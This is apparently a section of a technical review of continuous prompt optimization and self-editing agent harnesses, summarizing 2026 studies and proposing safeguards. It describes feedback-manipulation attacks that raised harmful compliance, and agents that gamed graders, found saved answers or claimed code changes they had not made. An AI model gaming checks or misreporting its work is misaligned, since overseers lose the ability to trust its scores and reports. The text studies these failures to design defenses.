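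### When someone manipulates the feedback

Continuous optimization also gives outsiders a way to influence the prompt. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* measured how much damage this could do by running TextGrad for 50 steps with GPT-4.1, starting from a one-sentence prompt. It tested each new prompt on 300 harmful requests that the optimizer had not used. With the starting prompt, the model complied with about 7% of them.

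When the researchers manipulated the feedback, compliance rose by as much as 48 points. With a different optimizer, it rose by 45 points. Changing only the users' requests had little effect with the default metric, a helpfulness score. Compliance fell by two points because the optimizer responded to the harmful requests by adding safety advice. With two other metrics, the same requests raised compliance by 16 and 18 points. The default score apparently penalized harmful answers more than the other two did.

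Another attack needed no access to the scoring system and raised compliance by 23 points. Marking users' text so that the optimizer could distinguish it from real feedback reduced the rise to seven points and didn't lower the helpfulness score. The defense adds only a few tokens, so any team that optimizes on user data should adopt it, but a seven-point rise is still too much for many products.

These figures are for the worst prompt at any of the 50 steps, and in most runs every training example was a harmful request. When only 10% of the examples were harmful, the same attack raised compliance by ten points. A team that tests one final prompt before releasing it would probably do better than these figures. A live loop has less protection, because a bad prompt from the middle of the run could already be in use.

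The helpfulness score was slightly lower under attack than in a normal run, which could serve as a warning, but a team would rarely have a normal run to compare against. A more dependable check is to test every new version on a fixed set of harmful requests and reject it if compliance rises. The researchers also suggest scoring outputs with several independent metrics and investigating when they disagree. Privacy rules can make attacks harder to notice, because the people who run the optimizer may not be allowed to read the conversations it learns from.

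### Matching the arrangement to the task

The benefit of updating more often depends on how fast the prompt gets worse. If quality falls at a steady rate and each update restores it fully, the average loss is

drift per day × days between updates / 2.

A prompt that loses one point a month and gets a monthly update is half a point below its best on average, so continuous optimization could gain at most half a point. If it lost a point a day, monthly updates would leave it 15 points below its best on average, and each day spent waiting for a reviewer would lose another point. Many changes are also sudden but known in advance, such as a new refund policy or the retirement of a model, and a person can start an optimization run for those without a continuous loop.

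More frequent updates also create more chances to release a bad version, since most later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments brought no real improvement. The harm from one bad version is roughly

requests per day × share that get the new prompt × extra failure rate × days until someone notices.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 requests a day and releases a new prompt that fails on an extra 5% of them. If the bank learns of the failures only from complaints 30 days later, the prompt will have produced 15,000 extra wrong answers. Giving the new prompt to only 2% of customers for the first month would reduce that to about 300. If a program detected the failures within an hour, even a full release would produce only about 20.

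| | Person starts and reviews | Scheduled proposals | Live updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of drift | Slow, or in steps known in advance | Noticeable over weeks | Noticeable within hours or days |
| Delay of labels | Any | Shorter than one cycle | Minutes |
| Quality of feedback | Needs expert judgment | People can check a sample | A program can verify it |
| Harm from a bad version | Serious or hard to undo | Moderate, and a limited release can contain it | Small and easy to reverse |

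A team should let a loop update the prompt by itself only if the task meets all four conditions in the last column. Fast drift alone is a poor reason to automate updates. News and fraud both change quickly, but the label for a suspected fraud may take weeks to arrive, and a program that learned from early guesses could become less accurate.

A team can also use different arrangements for different parts of a prompt. The bank could require human review before changing the prompt's rules on stolen cards, and let a loop update a short list of current service outages, which software can check against the bank's own systems. Facts like these may not need an optimizer, because ordinary code can insert them into each request.

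## What carries over to changes that agents write to themselves

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools. Researchers call everything around the model its harness: the prompts, skills, saved notes, tools and control code. Some agents now edit their own harness, or have a second agent edit it, using much the same cycle as a prompt optimizer.

The two practices already overlap. In *Beneath the Surface*, Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and three other methods on whole agent programs. In one run, GEPA's winning agent included changes to the source code that runs shell commands. The GEPA runs cost about $1,600 to $2,400 each with GPT-5.4, compared with an average of about $11 in Chen's prompt experiments.

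A compiled prompt and an agent's edit to itself can differ on six points:

| | Compiled prompt | Agent's edit to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change | A person | A person, a schedule, or the agent during its work |
| What may change | The prompts in a program | Prompts, skills, notes, tools and code, sometimes including the code that proposes changes |
| Who sets the metric | The developer | Usually the developer, but some agents judge their own work |
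| Who holds the test data | The developer | The developer, if the agent's file access excludes it |
| Is the text fixed before use? | Yes | Yes for a saved harness, no for notes written between tasks |
| Does the changed system write the next change? | Usually not | Often |

### How much the six points matter

In most published experiments, a person starts the run, as with a compile. But in one experiment in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Yike Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent had tools for rewriting its own skills and could call them at any time. A compile has a date and an owner, so someone knows that a test is due. When an agent edits its skills in the middle of a task, no one knows to test the change unless the surrounding software logs the edit and triggers a test.

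The range of possible changes matters more when an agent edits code than when it edits a prompt. A prompt affects only what the model reads, whereas code can switch to a stronger model or turn off a check. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues let an agent edit seven kinds of harness file but made the grader and the model settings read-only. Otherwise the agent could have raised its score by disabling the grader or giving the model more time to reason.

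However, code edits are sometimes less risky than text edits. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoSaddler* that edits to code and tools caused regressions about half as often as edits to text (8% against 17%) and fixed almost as many failures. This may be because a new rule in the prompt applies to every task, while a repaired tool affects only the tasks that use it.

On the third point, an agent does badly when it sets its own metric. When Yike Wang and colleagues withheld the test results and had the agent judge its own attempts, editing the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

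Test data is also harder to keep from an agent than from a prompt optimizer. An optimizer receives the examples a developer passes to it, but an agent with a command line can search for more, as Wahi's contract agent did when it found saved answers. The developer has to use file permissions to block the agent's access to the test data.

If a self-editing agent's search ends with a saved harness, a team can test that harness like a compiled prompt. But an agent that writes notes after each task uses them on the next one before anyone has tested them.

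The last point determines whether mistakes can compound. GEPA's reflection model doesn't run on the prompt it writes, so a bad prompt doesn't make it worse at writing prompts. HyperAgents, one of the methods in *Beneath the Surface*, can edit its own procedure for choosing and writing changes, and the new procedure applies from its next use. Its final agents were still more reliable than the starting ones in all four settings, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Those runs kept the evaluator fixed, so they don't show what would happen if the agent could edit that too.

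### When notes spread a mistake

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that save lessons after each task. They used GPT-5-mini on three web-browsing benchmarks and ran each setup three times. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent that kept no notes. This is only moderate evidence, because three runs give a rough measure of variation and chance alone would increase it in about half of the cases.

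The effect of task order is clearer. ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from both successes and failures, raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points in the usual order, which was not a statistically significant gain. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks, but real users won't send their tasks in that order.

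Ye and colleagues then read the notes. Many of them recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use because it had only a browser. In another case, a map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The grader occasionally accepted the resulting answer, so the agent saved the trick and used it on later tasks. The earlier the trick entered the notes, the more often the agent retrieved it.

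An optimizer could put the same bad rule into a compiled prompt, but a reviewer would have a chance to catch it before release. The shuffled runs recovered 31% of the loss when the note-writing model was given clearer instructions, the grading criteria and error messages from the website.

### Whether edited harnesses really improve

Yike Wang and colleagues compared harness editing with a much simpler use of computing power, which is to run the unchanged agent five times on each task and pick one attempt. They tested Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three models and the same budget of five rounds. They switched off the part of the method that searches for outside advice on the benchmark. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved:

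| Setting | Unchanged agent | Best of five attempts | Edited harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test results available | 68.2 | 72.3 | 67.4 |
| Test results available | 67.6 | 82.0 | 69.7 |
| New tasks | 63.2 | – | 63.2 |

The second row exaggerates the difference, because the tests also picked the winning attempt. If the edited harnesses get credit for a task solved in any of their five rounds, their score is 79.0%, still below 82.0%. The comparison also leaves out that later tasks can reuse a better harness without needing five attempts each.

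The third row is therefore the most relevant to a product, and it shows no gain. Lin and colleagues had reported a rise from 69.7% to 77.0%, but they measured it on the same tasks that guided the edits. The new result is not conclusive either, because it covers only 34 new tasks and the researchers used ten validation tasks to choose the winning harness.

Park and colleagues got better results with AutoSaddler, which uses one agent to diagnose failures and write fixes, another to draw lessons from each fix, and a third to combine earlier changes. The test tasks came from different groups than the training tasks. For coding, they trained on one software project, validated on two others and tested on three more. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 53.0% to 62.0% on 300 assistant tasks and from 37.3% to 46.9% on 237 coding tasks. It also rose from 40% to 50% on Terminal-Bench, a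 gain of only four tasks out of 40.

Each of those gains came from one optimization run. A second run on the assistant tasks gained 5.6 points instead of 9.0, so the improvement looks real but its size is uncertain. The two studies tested different methods, so their results don't contradict each other. AutoSaddler may also have had more room to improve on Terminal-Bench, where the same model started at 40%, compared with 63% in Yike Wang and colleagues' test of new tasks. This explanation is tentative because the tasks and starting harnesses also differed.

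Self-editing worked best when the agent adapted to one unfamiliar task with constant feedback. Yike Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness as it played 25 video-game puzzles from ARC-AGI-3. The agent scored 77.5 on average, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness. It adapted its harness to individual games, so the result doesn't show that a rewritten harness would help with the next game.

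Luck in selection, which inflates the scores of compiled prompts, is a larger problem for agents because their results on long tasks vary more between attempts. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated every version from 16 Terminal-Bench runs of GEPA and a simpler relative of SkillOpt. The validation gains reached 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, which used one attempt per task, but were between +0.4 and −3.2 points when re-evaluated with eight.

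Zeng and colleagues also collected 100 candidate skills and checked whether one trial run per task could identify the better of two. It was right 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Better skills did exist but were hard to find. In a separate pool of 100, picking the best one for each task gained about three points more than luck would explain.

### Practices that transfer

A limited edit space works for agents as well as for prompts. AutoSaddler gives its editing agent a list of permitted kinds of change and a schedule for trying them. Without these, its score on the assistant tasks fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. The list also broadened the search, because an unguided agent made 91.5% of its edits to text and seldom tried a new tool. SkillOpt instead limits the number of edits, which keeps each change small enough to read.

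An agent that writes a change should also have no access to the data used to judge it. AutoSaddler's editor cannot open the evaluation code or the benchmark data, and its changes must do well on validation tasks from other groups. When Park and colleagues removed the validation check, along with the step that draws lessons from each edit, the score fell to 50.6%, below the unedited agent's 53.0%. In that version, one edit forced the agent to use a new tool whenever it tried to send a message, and the share of previously solved validation tasks that the agent failed rose from 8% to 22%.

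Comparing the changed version with the unchanged one is just as important, and the comparison should include a test of how much the unchanged version's results vary. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as copies that had trained on their own answers. With a single answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to learn six of 200 math problems and forget nine. In a test with 128 answers per problem, it also appeared to master seven of 25 competition problems that it had never solved before.

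Xu and colleagues studied changes to a model's weights, not its harness, but random variation would affect a harness comparison in the same way. In *Beneath the Surface*, all 16 edited agents solved some tasks that the original never had in eight attempts, and failed some that it had solved. One raised average success by 5.2 points but lost ten tasks that the original had solved. Some of these gains and losses must be noise, because an agent that solves a task one time in eight has a 34% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Running the original agent for another eight attempts at each task would show how much is noise.

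*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that only 19% of 90 studies of self-improvement included null controls, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance of changes.

Agents can also keep a fuller record of their changes than most optimizers do. In Lin and colleagues' system, the version history lists each edit separately, with the failures that prompted it, the suspected cause and the expected effects. The system can undo an edit one file at a time. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also recommends such records, as well as isolated test environments, fixed regression tests and human approval for risky changes.

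### Practices that weaken

Read-only files prevent an agent from changing the grader, but the agent can still learn what the grader rewards. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for self-editing methods. They took a one-sentence rule from each edited agent and added it to the original agent, which recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Often the rule only matched answers to the format the grader required. When they corrected the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Compiled prompts have the same weakness, but an agent that can run experiments and write code has more ways to find these shortcuts.

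Before-and-after comparisons become less reliable if the agent chooses when to change. If it edits itself after a run of failures, its results will probably improve even if the edit does nothing, because a run of failures is partly bad luck. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks at the same time removes this effect, but a team can do that only if it keeps the old version and knows that an edit took place.

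Testing each edit can also miss a slow decline. Hu and Tang's model of selection includes a case in which every proposed change is slightly harmful and the test is too noisy to detect the harm. Suppose each edit lowers the success rate by one point and the test has a standard error of five points. A rule that keeps any edit with a higher score will accept a harmful edit 42% of the time. After 50 proposals, the agent will have accepted about 21 edits and lost about 21 points.

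This calculation assumes new test tasks for each decision. A stricter rule such as PACE would let fewer of these edits through, but it would also reject many small improvements. A direct comparison with the original agent is a better safeguard, because even the same noisy test would easily detect a 21-point loss. The team should keep the original version and schedule that comparison after a set number of edits.

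Edits that help on their own can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues added the new notes, tools and control code to the original agent one at a time, and the three gains added up to 11.1 points. The complete harness, which also had a new system prompt, gained only 7.3 points. The system prompt lowered the score when they added it alone, and several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks. The finished harness therefore needs to be tested as a whole, even if each edit has passed its own test.

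### Whether agents' explanations make review easier

An agent's changes are arguably easier to review than a compiled prompt. An optimizer scores its candidates, but it doesn't write new tests or predict which requests a sentence will affect. An agent can do both and can describe the change for the reviewer.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their proposed changes generally matched the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 proposals from five coding agents and flagged a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The true rate may be higher, because their automatic check missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample that people had labeled. The flagged rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

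The most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made. This accounted for 45% of the partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions that people classified. A reviewer can catch it by comparing the description with the code. But these were mostly ordinary software changes, and an accurate description of an edit doesn't show that the edit works.

Lin and colleagues tested that more directly. Before each round, their agent listed the tasks it expected its edits to fix and those it thought they might break. It named 51% of the tasks that were later fixed, about five times as many as random guessing would. It named only 11% of the tasks that broke, about twice as many as guessing would, and most of the tasks it warned about did not break.

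An agent's explanation therefore helps a reviewer understand what an edit is meant to do, and gives them more to check than an unexplained line in a compiled prompt, but it is a poor guide to side effects. The reviewer should check the explanation against the change itself, then compare the old and new versions on tasks the agent did not mention, where most of the unforeseen failures will be.
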